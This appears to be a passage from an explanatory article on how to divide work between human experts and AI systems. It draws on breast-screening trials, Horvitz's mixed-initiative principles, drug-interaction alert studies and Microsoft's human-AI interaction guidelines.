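Correlation neglect also may not be the main problem in practice. In November the same six researchers published a version for yes-or-no decisions that also accounts for how much people trust the AI. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, fitted it to ChatBench, a set of records of online workers who answered exam questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. The workers got 85.1 percent right with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the AI alone got 88.4 percent. The estimated overlap was only about 0.2 in mathematics and close to zero in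 moral reasoning, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The workers lost accuracy mostly because they gave the AI's answer only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

The participants were crowd workers and the models are long out of date, so the method carries over to doctors or lawyers but the percentages don't. Anyone who has the expert's answers, the AI's answers, their joint answers and the correct answers can estimate the overlap, and the 1,000-contract table is a rough way to start.

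### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Researchers have tested the division of work most thoroughly in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. In Britain, fewer than 1 percent of these mammograms show signs of cancer, so radiologists, who are in short supply, spend much of their time reading normal ones.

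A radiologist and an AI system don't miss all the same cancers, even when they look at the same picture. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system tested on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system flagged 25 percent of the *interval cancers*, which are cancers that come to light between screenings, after the human readers have found nothing.

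Sweden's MASAI trial tested dividing the work by type of case. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

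*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the trial's three analyses. The interim analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among all the women, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29 percent increase in cancers detected that was unlikely to be due to chance. The number of readings fell by 44 percent.

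That left open whether so much less reading would let more cancers slip through. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the answer after two years of follow-up:

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
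| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The widely reported "12 percent reduction" comes from the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates, which is 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* lists it among the findings, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls it something that AI-assisted screening "achieved". The figure accurately describes the women in the trial, of whom 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other had an interval cancer, but it isn't an established effect of the AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time.

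The trial did establish *non-inferiority*, meaning that the AI-supported method was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had chosen in advance. They set the margin at 20 percent, and the worst case in the confidence interval was 18 percent, so the method passed narrowly. The result is very useful for a health service with too few radiologists, because it means the service can cut the reading by nearly half without a large rise in missed cancers.

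The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI support and about 260 without. Sensitivity rose mainly because of these extra cancers, as the number of interval cancers differed by only 11. Without AI, radiologists would probably have found many of the extra cancers at the next screening, though finding them sooner may still save lives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, points out that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. But some could be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. As Sánchez notes, none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

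MASAI also tested two uses of the software together, sorting the mammograms and marking them, so its results don't show how much of the extra detection came from the marks and how much from sending the riskiest images to two people.

The German PRAIM study, whose results appeared in 2025 in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used a different arrangement. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, while the software tagged some images as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted another look. Among 463,094 women at 12 sites, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women when using it. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also referred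 some women for further assessment even though the software had tagged their images as normal, and 20 of these women had cancer.

The safety net is a good way to address double counting because the radiologist decides first and sees the AI's assessment only when it adds something. Still, PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because it was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they used it more often when it had already tagged the images as normal. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that may not have removed all of the difference between the groups.

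Adding AI does not reliably increase detection. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies from 2017 to 2024 covering just over a million screenings. On average, the programmes with AI found about as many cancers and called back about as many women as two human readers did.

### AI in place of a reader

Gommers said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the trial "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read every image. That is true, but for most women in the AI group the software replaced the second radiologist. Two studies from 2026 went further in testing AI as a replacement.

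Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues. AI passed every low-risk mammogram as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent.

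For every 1,000 women, that is one more cancer found and seven more women called back. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the weights in step 4, since a callback means days of worry and sometimes a needle biopsy. The extra cancers must have come from the AI-supported reading of the other third, since no one read the low-risk images. A hospital could therefore, in principle, keep the AI-supported reading and still have a radiologist glance at the low-risk images. The researchers asked for more work on the legal and safety questions that unread images raise.

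In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from two London centres and replaced the second radiologist's decision with that of Google's AI system. In Britain, when the two readers disagree, further readers decide the case, a step called *arbitration*. Earlier studies had mostly simulated this step, but Warren and colleagues had 22 readers do it, in pairs.

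The new arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. It halved the number of ordinary readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but the AI's readings differed from the first reader's more often than a second human's would have, so arbitrations rose by 53 percent. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five readings, the centres would still save about 40 percent of the reading time.

In arbitration, pairs of readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32 percent of the women who went on to have an interval cancer, twice the share that two human readers had flagged. After arbitration, only 9 percent of the women with interval cancers were still flagged.

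The pairs had some reason to overrule the AI. They cleared nearly 3,900 false alarms by the same process. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases in which the researchers knew the cancer's position, the AI had marked the wrong place, so even a reader who checked the mark carefully would have seen nothing there. But in 24 cases the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.

This probably explains why simulations of the same design look better. In the study of five British services, which used the same version of Google's system, replacing the second reader in simulation raised detection by 17.7 percent. Warren and colleagues had real people settle the disagreements and found no significant increase. As with the law firm, a party that makes different mistakes helps only to the extent that someone can tell which of its answers to believe. A designer who adds an AI reader without changing how arbitrators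 see its reasons may save time but gain little else.

England launched a much larger trial of AI in breast cancer screening, EDITH, in November 2026, at a cost of £10 million. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that at least one radiologist will read each image, and that the health service will change its practice only if reading with AI is shown to be as safe and effective as the present method. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

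### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research think that radiology has relied too much on having a doctor and an AI system judge the same image. In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), they point to experiments in which radiologists made poor use of AI advice, and argue for giving each side its own part of the work. They describe three arrangements, which a department could combine:

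- *AI first*: the software gathers the patient's history and earlier results, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- *Doctor first*: the radiologist interprets the scan, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- *Case allocation*: the software handles clear-cut cases, radiologists handle difficult ones, and both look at those in between.

In terms of the Bayesian model, case allocation is attractive because nobody has to merge two opinions about one image and risk counting the same evidence twice. The trials give it some support, since the Córdoba study is a fairly pure example of case allocation and MASAI comes close.

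There is much less evidence for the other two arrangements, and separating the roles mostly moves errors to the handover. If the software summarises a patient's records and leaves out an old operation, the radiologist may mistake a scar for a tumour and have no reason to suspect the summary. When two parties judge the same scan, a disagreement gives some warning. An AI-first department therefore needs an easy way to spot omissions, such as linking each line of the summary to the original record and occasionally checking summaries against full files.

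Case allocation also leaves radiologists with images that are harder on average and more likely to show cancer. The 44 percent cut in MASAI was in the number of readings, so the percentage of hours saved may well be smaller.

### The tasks that workers want to keep

None of these calculations includes what the experts want. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), a Stanford team that included Brynjolfsson, asked 1,500 US workers what they wanted from AI across 844 tasks in 104 occupations. They also had AI specialists rate how well AI could do each task, and compiled the results in a database called WORKBank.

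Workers said how much they would like an AI system to do a task completely, after considering whether they enjoyed it and whether losing it might threaten their job. They favoured automation for 46.1 percent of the tasks, and the reason they gave most often was that it would free their time for more valuable work. Tax preparers, for instance, were very happy to give up scheduling appointments with clients. Workers in the arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1 percent of tasks.

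The survey also asked how much human involvement a task should have, using a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

| Level | Who does the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does it entirely by itself |
| H2 | The AI does it with a little human input at key points |
| H3 | Person and AI work as equal partners |
| H4 | The person leads, and the AI can't finish without substantial input |
| H5 | The task depends on continuous human involvement |

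Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, this scale describes who does the work, so it is a better guide to whether a design counts as augmentation. The lawyer who approves a forty-page brief after a glance would be near H1.

In 45.2 percent of occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. For 47.5 percent of tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the AI specialists thought necessary. Part of that gap could come from self-interest and part from knowledge the specialists lacked, such as how often a seemingly routine task isn't routine, but the survey can't separate the two. It also dates from the first half of 2025, when few of these workers had used a capable agent, so its ratings of what AI could do are now too low, and some of the workers' preferences may have changed with experience.

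Workers' preferences are weak evidence about who does a task better, but they can help a firm decide which tasks to automate first. The firm can expect little resistance if it starts with tasks that AI does well and staff would gladly give up. Automating a task that the AI does equally well but staff want to keep has to save enough to justify an argument. Developers don't seem to have started with the tasks workers want to give up. When Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks in WORKBank, 41 percent of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

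## Deciding when the AI should act, ask or wait

After a department gives a task to software, either a person or the software still has to start it. Software that books follow-up scans could book one as soon as the radiologist dictates "repeat in six months", ask her first, or wait until she clicks a button. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the designer chooses among these options in advance. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed that the software choose each time, by weighing how likely the person is to want the action against the harm a wrong guess would do. *Mixed initiative* is the usual name for an arrangement in which either the person or the system may start, steer or stop an action.

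### LookOut

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an experimental addition to Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it. Depending on the result, it then

- did nothing, so that she carried on by hand or clicked LookOut's icon if she wanted help
- asked whether she wanted to make an appointment
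- or opened an appointment with the details filled in, for her to correct and save.

The probability came from a text classifier, which in effect gave each feature of a message a weight and added up the weights. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier kept learning during use. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

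LookOut searched the text for a date and time to fill in the appointment. It worked out relative dates from the day the sender wrote, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. When it couldn't find a particular day and hour, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. If a colleague had suggested meeting "later in the week", the user would see that week and choose a slot herself. This still saved her the steps of opening the calendar and finding the week.

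An offer of help is distracting if it appears before the user has finished reading. Horvitz therefore recorded how long people looked at a message before they began scheduling by hand. They took longer over longer messages, but the time followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off for the longest ones. LookOut used a curve like this to decide how long to wait before offering help, and could fit a new curve to each user.

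Those timings, from "several users", are the paper's only data on people's behaviour. Horvitz reported no controlled comparison of how well people worked with and without LookOut, and didn't compare its calculated choices with a simple rule such as always asking. So the paper gives a clear method and a working example, but no evidence that anyone scheduled meetings faster.

### The twelve principles

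Horvitz drew up twelve principles for such systems. The table keeps his numbers but groups the principles by the problem each one addresses.

| Problem | Principle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The automation may not be worth having | 1. Add significant value | Filling in an appointment has to be better than typing it |
| The system doesn't know what the user wants | 2. Consider uncertainty about the user's goals | LookOut estimates a probability for each message |
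| | 4. Choose actions by their expected costs and benefits | It acts only if that is likely to leave the user better off |
| | 5. Use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties | It asks when the probability is middling |
| Help may come at a bad moment | 3. Consider the user's attention | It gives the user time to read |
| Some guesses will be wrong | 6. Let the user start and stop the service directly | She can click the icon or say "go away" |
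| | 7. Make poor guesses cheap | A question disappears if she ignores it |
| | 8. Match the precision of the service to the uncertainty | A vague date brings up a week, not an hour |
| | 9. Let the user refine the result | She edits the appointment before saving it |
| The two will work together again | 10. Behave in socially appropriate ways | LookOut apologises briefly and leaves |
| | 11. Remember recent interactions | She can refer to "that meeting" without describing it again |
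| | 12. Keep learning by observation | Her own scheduling supplies new training examples |

Principle 1 also rules out building complex reasoning systems to make up for a badly designed interface, which Horvitz warned against. If lawyers can't find the button that compares two drafts, moving the button is easier than predicting when they will want it.

Principles 6 to 9 are meant for a system that will often guess wrong, and following them makes its accuracy matter less. Principle 8 is probably the most useful to designers of expert tools. For example, an AI system that can't tell whether a clause breaks a client's policy can still open the contract at the right page.

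Principle 6 also helps with principle 12. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, points out that these systems get feedback when someone rejects a suggestion, but usually get none when they stay silent and someone needed help. LookOut partly solved this problem, because a user who opened the calendar by hand showed that the system should have offered help.

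### The action threshold

The calculation behind principle 4 starts from four outcomes. Either the user has the goal in question or she doesn't, and either the system acts or it doesn't. Each outcome gets a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Here is one set of values, with a row for asking that will be needed shortly:

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
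| The system acts | 1 | 0.2 |
| It does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| It asks | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Doing nothing is still worth 0.4 when she wants an appointment, since she can make it herself. If $p$ is the probability that she wants one, the average value of each choice is

$$\text{acting: } p\,u(\text{act, goal})+(1-p)\,u(\text{act, no goal})$$

$$\text{not acting: } p\,u(\text{no act, goal})+(1-p)\,u(\text{no act, no goal})$$

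Now let $B$ be the benefit of acting when she wants it, $u(\text{act, goal})-u(\text{no act, goal})$, and let $C$ be the cost of acting when she doesn't, $u(\text{no act, no goal})-u(\text{act, no goal})$. Acting is the better choice when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$. The two are equal at the *action threshold*:

$$p^*=\frac{C}{C+B}$$

In the example, $C$ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and $B$ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so $p^*$ is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. The system should act if its confidence is above 54 percent.

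Asking is worth less than acting when she wants the appointment, because she has to answer first, but it does much less damage when she doesn't. For any $p$, the values of the three choices are $0.9-0.5p$ for waiting, $0.7+0.15p$ for asking and $0.2+0.8p$ for acting. Waiting is best below 0.31, asking is best from there to 0.77, and acting is best above that. If the system couldn't ask, it would act whenever $p$ was above 0.54, so asking replaces action between 0.54 and 0.77. This depends on questions being little trouble to answer. If asking were worth 0.2 less, whether or not she wanted the appointment, it would never be the best choice.

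The thresholds move with the user's situation. If she is deep in other work and the value of an unwanted appointment window falls from 0.2 to 0, the system should act only above a probability of 0.82. A question would presumably annoy her more too. If the value of an unneeded question also falls, from 0.7 to 0.5, the system should wait below 0.47 and act above 0.77, so it asks over a narrower range. Being in a hurry can have the opposite effect, because doing the job by hand is then a greater burden.

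LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier than choosing six utilities, but a user who sets one is still implicitly deciding how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other.

Tang and colleagues extend the rule to any number of actions. If the value of each action is a straight line in $p$, the system should take the action whose line is highest, and the thresholds are the values of $p$ where the highest line changes. They also explain when a fixed threshold fails. An assistant may estimate a 95 percent chance that a lawyer wants help but have nothing useful to offer, so that probability alone is not enough to decide whether to act. Staying silent also has value, because the system can still help later with better information. If a colleague is about to send a second email with the date in it, waiting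 a few minutes is better than asking now.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz had worked on the same problem before LookOut. In 1993, Microsoft Research began the Lumière project, an attempt to infer what Excel users needed help with. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which people worked on spreadsheets while an "experimental help system" sent them advice. The system was really a human expert in another room who could see only the user's screen.

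The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice was surprisingly harmful. When users began trying the features it mentioned, the experts took this as confirmation of their guess and sent more advice in the same direction. With practice, the experts spoke up less often and made their advice conditional ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). The experiment suggests that a user's acceptance of a suggestion is poor evidence that it was right, which is also a problem for any system that learns from what users accept.

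The Lumière prototype for Excel estimated the probability that the user would welcome help and opened a small window when the probability passed a threshold. The window had a slider for "bother me less" or "bother me more", which moved the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

In 1997, Microsoft released a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant, an animated character whose default form, a paperclip, soon became known as Clippy. It covered thousands of possible goals but looked at only the user's last few actions, and it kept no record of how skilled the user was. Horvitz and colleagues report that Microsoft left out the part that decided when to offer help, so the Bayesian system answered only when the user asked for something. According to Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, the Office team added simpler rules that made the character appear with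 tips, and the researchers worried that this would distract people.

Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant, offered to help write a letter when someone typed an address followed by "Dear", no matter how many letters that person had already written. Many users hated it. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and removed it from Office 2007.

People often say that the paperclip's product team ignored a sound theory. That reading is fair, but it comes from the researchers whose method the company left out, and nobody tested that method on the public. Users might still have disliked a paperclip with a well-chosen threshold for acting, only less often.

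### A drug-interaction alert

Doctors have faced a version of this problem for decades. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking it with the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes dangerous bleeding more likely. When a doctor orders both, the prescribing software can do nothing, show a warning and require her to confirm, or block the order. The "goal" in Horvitz's formula here is whether she would change the prescription if she thought about the interaction.

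At first the rule seems to favour frequent warnings. If a needed warning does 50 times as much good as a needless one does harm, then $p^*$ is 1/51, and the software should warn her whenever there is more than a 2 percent chance that she would change the order. This policy could be right even if most of its warnings were needless, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that the software warns too often. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at UZ Leuven, a Belgian hospital, overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions. Taken at face value, that means an alert had about a 12 percent chance of being wanted, which would justify it if a needed alert did more than about 7.5 times as much good as a needless one did harm.

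But nobody knows those utilities well. Penn Medicine describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened, or a "nearly hard stop" for this pair of drugs. It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Clinicians gave up the second drug after 57.2 percent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 percent under the usual procedure. The hospital's review board still ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The researchers had counted every abandoned order as a success, but some patients, including some with HIV, do need both drugs.

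The probabilities are just as hard to get right. A threshold works only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that the user turns out to have the goal in about 70 percent of the cases the system rates at 70 percent. Half the messages in LookOut's training set concerned scheduling, but in someone's real inbox the share might be 5 percent. A message that rates 80 percent under an even split should then rate about 17 percent. Unless somebody corrects for the difference, the system in the earlier example opens an appointment when it should do nothing. Many drug alerts don't use probabilities at all. The software only checks whether two drugs are on a list of harmful pairs, so the alert appears even for a patient who has safely taken both for years.

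A hospital could try to learn the probabilities from how doctors respond to alerts, as principle 12 recommends, but overrides are hard to interpret. In the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed, doctors overrode between 56 and 96 percent of drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers considered between 0 and 95 percent of those overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and the researchers judged 68.2 percent of the overrides appropriate. A system that treated every override as proof of a needless alert would have misclassified the other third.

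### Alert fatigue

The threshold rule doesn't account for how one interruption affects the next. Clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts. They accepted about a fifth of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the likelihood of accepting any one reminder was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit.

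If extra reminders cause that fall, then beyond some point, sending more reminders leads clinicians to accept fewer in total. Compared with a clinician who gets one reminder per visit, one who gets two would accept 1.4 times as many, one who gets three would accept 1.47 times as many, and one who gets four would accept 1.37 times as many. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. However, these figures compare different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways, so the exact peak is not reliable.

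Clinicians who received more repeat alerts also accepted fewer reminders. Between a quarter and a third of the alerts repeated one that the same clinician had received for the same patient within the year. Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a new reminder over the months after its introduction. If that holds elsewhere, removing duplicates will do more good than redesigning old alerts to look new.

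Timing may explain some of the rest. The reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the chart for another reason. LookOut's delay was meant to prevent this mistake.

Fatigue also raises the threshold. If the doctor takes in only one needed warning in ten, the benefit of a needed warning in the earlier example falls from 50 times the harm of an unneeded one to 5 times, and $p^*$ rises from 2 percent to 17. Ignored warnings are therefore a reason for designers to cut warnings rather than add them. When nine Dutch intensive care units limited their alerts to high-risk drug combinations, patients received 12 percent fewer of those combinations.

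A system that can't raise its alert threshold can make each false alarm less disruptive. Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, report an experiment with about 1,700 doctors in India. For a randomly chosen group, the prescribing software highlighted major drug interactions but let the doctors carry on without responding. They made 8.6 percent fewer interaction errors than doctors who saw no highlights. At first they mostly removed drugs the software had flagged. Over time they also began to avoid harmful pairs before any prompt appeared, including pairs the software had never shown them. They saw as many patients as before.

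This is good evidence that a prompt can help without requiring an answer, though the effect is modest and the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary pop-ups. Majumdar also works for HealthPlix, which makes the software. By contrast, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 percent, and reminders, which doctors could easily dismiss, stopped just under 1 percent. The three types of message covered different kinds of error, so format can't explain the whole gap. Even so, a hospital that uses gentle prompts for everything should expect doctors to miss some serious warnings.

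Another option is for the AI to alert someone other than the person making the decision. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a tool that reviews prescriptions and sends its alerts to pharmacists, who pass on the ones that matter. Only 14 to 57 percent of the alerts are correct, which would be too many false alarms for a prescriber but is more tolerable for someone whose job is to check prescriptions. Because false alarms are less disruptive to pharmacists, the threshold for sending an alert can stay low.

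An assistant that watches several things at once can interrupt its user too often. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) imagines an assistant that notices an urgent warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event and a health alert within a few minutes. Each might pass its own threshold for an interruption, yet three interruptions in a row would be a failure. Several AI agents that share one supervisor can also interrupt too often between them, even if no single agent asks too much.

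### More than one possible goal

A doctor who sees the warfarin alert might want a different antibiotic, a lower dose of warfarin or an extra blood test. Suppose the software estimates a 40 percent chance that she wants the different antibiotic, 30 percent for the lower dose and 25 percent for the test, which add up to 95 percent. The software has to compare the threshold for acting with the probability of a particular action, not with the total. With the utilities from the LookOut example, 95 percent is well above that threshold, but 40 percent is in the range for asking. If the software changed the antibiotic without asking, it would be wrong more often than right.

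The right goal may also be missing from the list. In the position paper *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) object that mixed-initiative systems are designed as if somebody has already specified the possible goals. If the patient is due to stop warfarin next week before an operation, and the software has no record of this, its probabilities can be perfectly calibrated across the wrong set of options. A question with fixed answers won't reveal the problem either. Designers therefore have a reason to leave room for answers they didn't expect, though Kaur and colleagues argue their point without testing it.

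The point an assistant is most uncertain about isn't always the best one to ask about. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built REVOIR, an assistant that estimates how useful a question would be before asking it (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). It lists what the user might mean, simulates the likely answers, and estimates how much each would improve its next action. Then it subtracts a penalty for asking. If every answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value, however uncertain the assistant is.

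In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned more, so better reasoning alone may not make an assistant ask when it should. The users were simulated by another language model, which, unlike a person, doesn't tire of answering questions. Asking first often added nothing when the user could easily correct the assistant after it had acted, and this result probably carries over best to real users. For example, an assistant may do better to write a first draft of a letter and let the lawyer object than to ask questions first.

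Questions can also have a downside that the user doesn't notice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make people feel better understood and readier to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems. The effect was strongest for the points the questions had covered. A doctor who has just answered two sensible questions about a patient's kidneys may check the resulting dose less carefully. In the utility table, asking would then be worth less than 0.85 even when she wants the help.

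### Actions that can't be undone

LookOut could risk guessing because it didn't save appointments until the user approved them. An AI agent that cancels a prescription or files a document with a court has no such safeguard. Suppose software estimates a 99 percent probability that a doctor wants to stop a patient's warfarin. That is far above any threshold discussed so far, but if the software stops the drug for 1,000 such patients, about ten will lose a drug that their doctors wanted them to keep taking to prevent a stroke.

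In principle, assigning that mistake a low enough utility would solve the problem. A threshold of 99.9 percent means that $C$ is 999 times $B$. But few people can say whether the right ratio is 100 or 10,000, and the decision depends on it. Tang and colleagues therefore apply two limits before the system weighs any benefits. The action must have a verified authorisation, and the probability of severe harm must stay below a fixed maximum. Near certainty that a doctor would agree does not count as authorisation. If either condition fails, the system may ask or stay silent but may not act.

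*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a system should defer to an expert when she is likely to do better by enough to justify asking her. This isn't always when the system is least sure. If a doctor would also be guessing, her answer adds little. Deferring is also most useful before the agent commits to an action. An agent about to send a revised contract to forty clients should raise its doubt about a clause before it sends the first email. If it waits until twenty have gone out, the lawyer's answer can spare only the other twenty clients a correction.

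## Checking the interaction against 18 guidelines

Software that acts only when it should may still leave a lawyer unable to undo what it did or unaware of how often it is wrong. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses two decades of design advice into 18 short rules that someone can check by using a product. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and Horvitz was a co-author. They grouped the rules by when a user is likely to need them.

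| Phase | Guideline | Closest of Horvitz's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | G1. Make clear what the system can do | |
| | G2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | |
| During interaction | G3. Time services based on context | 3 |
| | G4. Show contextually relevant information | |
| | G5. Match relevant social norms | 10 |
| | G6. Mitigate social biases | |
| When wrong | G7. Support efficient invocation | 6 |
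| | G8. Support efficient dismissal | 6 |
| | G9. Support efficient correction | 9 |
| | G10. Scope services when in doubt | 8 |
| | G11. Make clear why the system did what it did | |
| Over time | G12. Remember recent interactions | 11 |
| | G13. Learn from user behavior | 12 |
| | G14. Update and adapt cautiously | |
| | G15. Encourage granular feedback | |
| | G16. Convey the consequences of user actions | |
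| | G17. Provide global controls | |
| | G18. Notify users about changes | |

Amershi and colleagues count eight guidelines that match principles from Horvitz's 1999 paper. The last column is one reading of which eight they are.

Invocation (G7) and dismissal (G8) come under "when wrong" because they deal with the two mistakes software can make about whether someone wants help. If it offers nothing when a lawyer wants a clause checked, she should be able to call it up quickly, and if it appears uninvited, she should be able to dismiss it. G10 applies when it is unclear what she wants, and means offering a choice or doing less. For instance, one phone keyboard showed three or four possible words instead of completing the word itself.

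Several of the "over time" guidelines are easy to confuse. G12 covers short-term memory, as when a search engine can answer "who is he married to" after a search for an actor. G13 covers habits the system learns over weeks. G15 covers feedback on a single item, like marking one email as important, while G17 covers settings that apply to everything. A music service followed G14 when it refreshed only the suggestions below the song a listener had picked. A social network followed G16 by telling users that hiding an advertisement would affect which ones appeared later.

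### From 168 recommendations to 18

The team collected 168 recommendations from industry guidance, articles and research papers, and three members sorted them into 35 concepts. They cut these to 20 by dropping concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), suited only one kind of product, or had nothing specific to do with AI.

Eleven team members then looked for each of the 20 guidelines in 13 real products and revised the list to 18. They merged some guidelines and removed others that they could rarely observe. They split a single guideline about invocation, correction and dismissal into three, because a designer can't say clearly whether a product follows a guideline with "and" in it.

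Because of this preference for visible rules, Amershi and colleagues left out Horvitz's central idea of choosing actions by their expected costs and benefits, since that choice happens inside the model. Someone checking a product can see that it asks a question, but not whether it asks at the right probability. A team that follows the 18 guidelines therefore still has to work out its action thresholds separately.

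*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared Microsoft's 18 guidelines with Google's and Apple's, and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

### What 49 practitioners found

For the main evaluation, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 people who worked in or studied interface design. Each took one feature of a popular consumer product, such as route planning in a navigation app, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. There were 20 products, two from each of ten categories. After the team had removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 examples remained:

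| Judgment | Examples |
|---|---|
| The product follows the guideline | 313 |
| The product violates it | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| The guideline does not apply | 106 |

Participants found clearly more violations than applications of the guidelines on explaining behaviour (G11), saying how well the system works (G2) and providing global controls (G17). They could often imagine a useful explanation but couldn't find one. For example, a navigation app called its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria.

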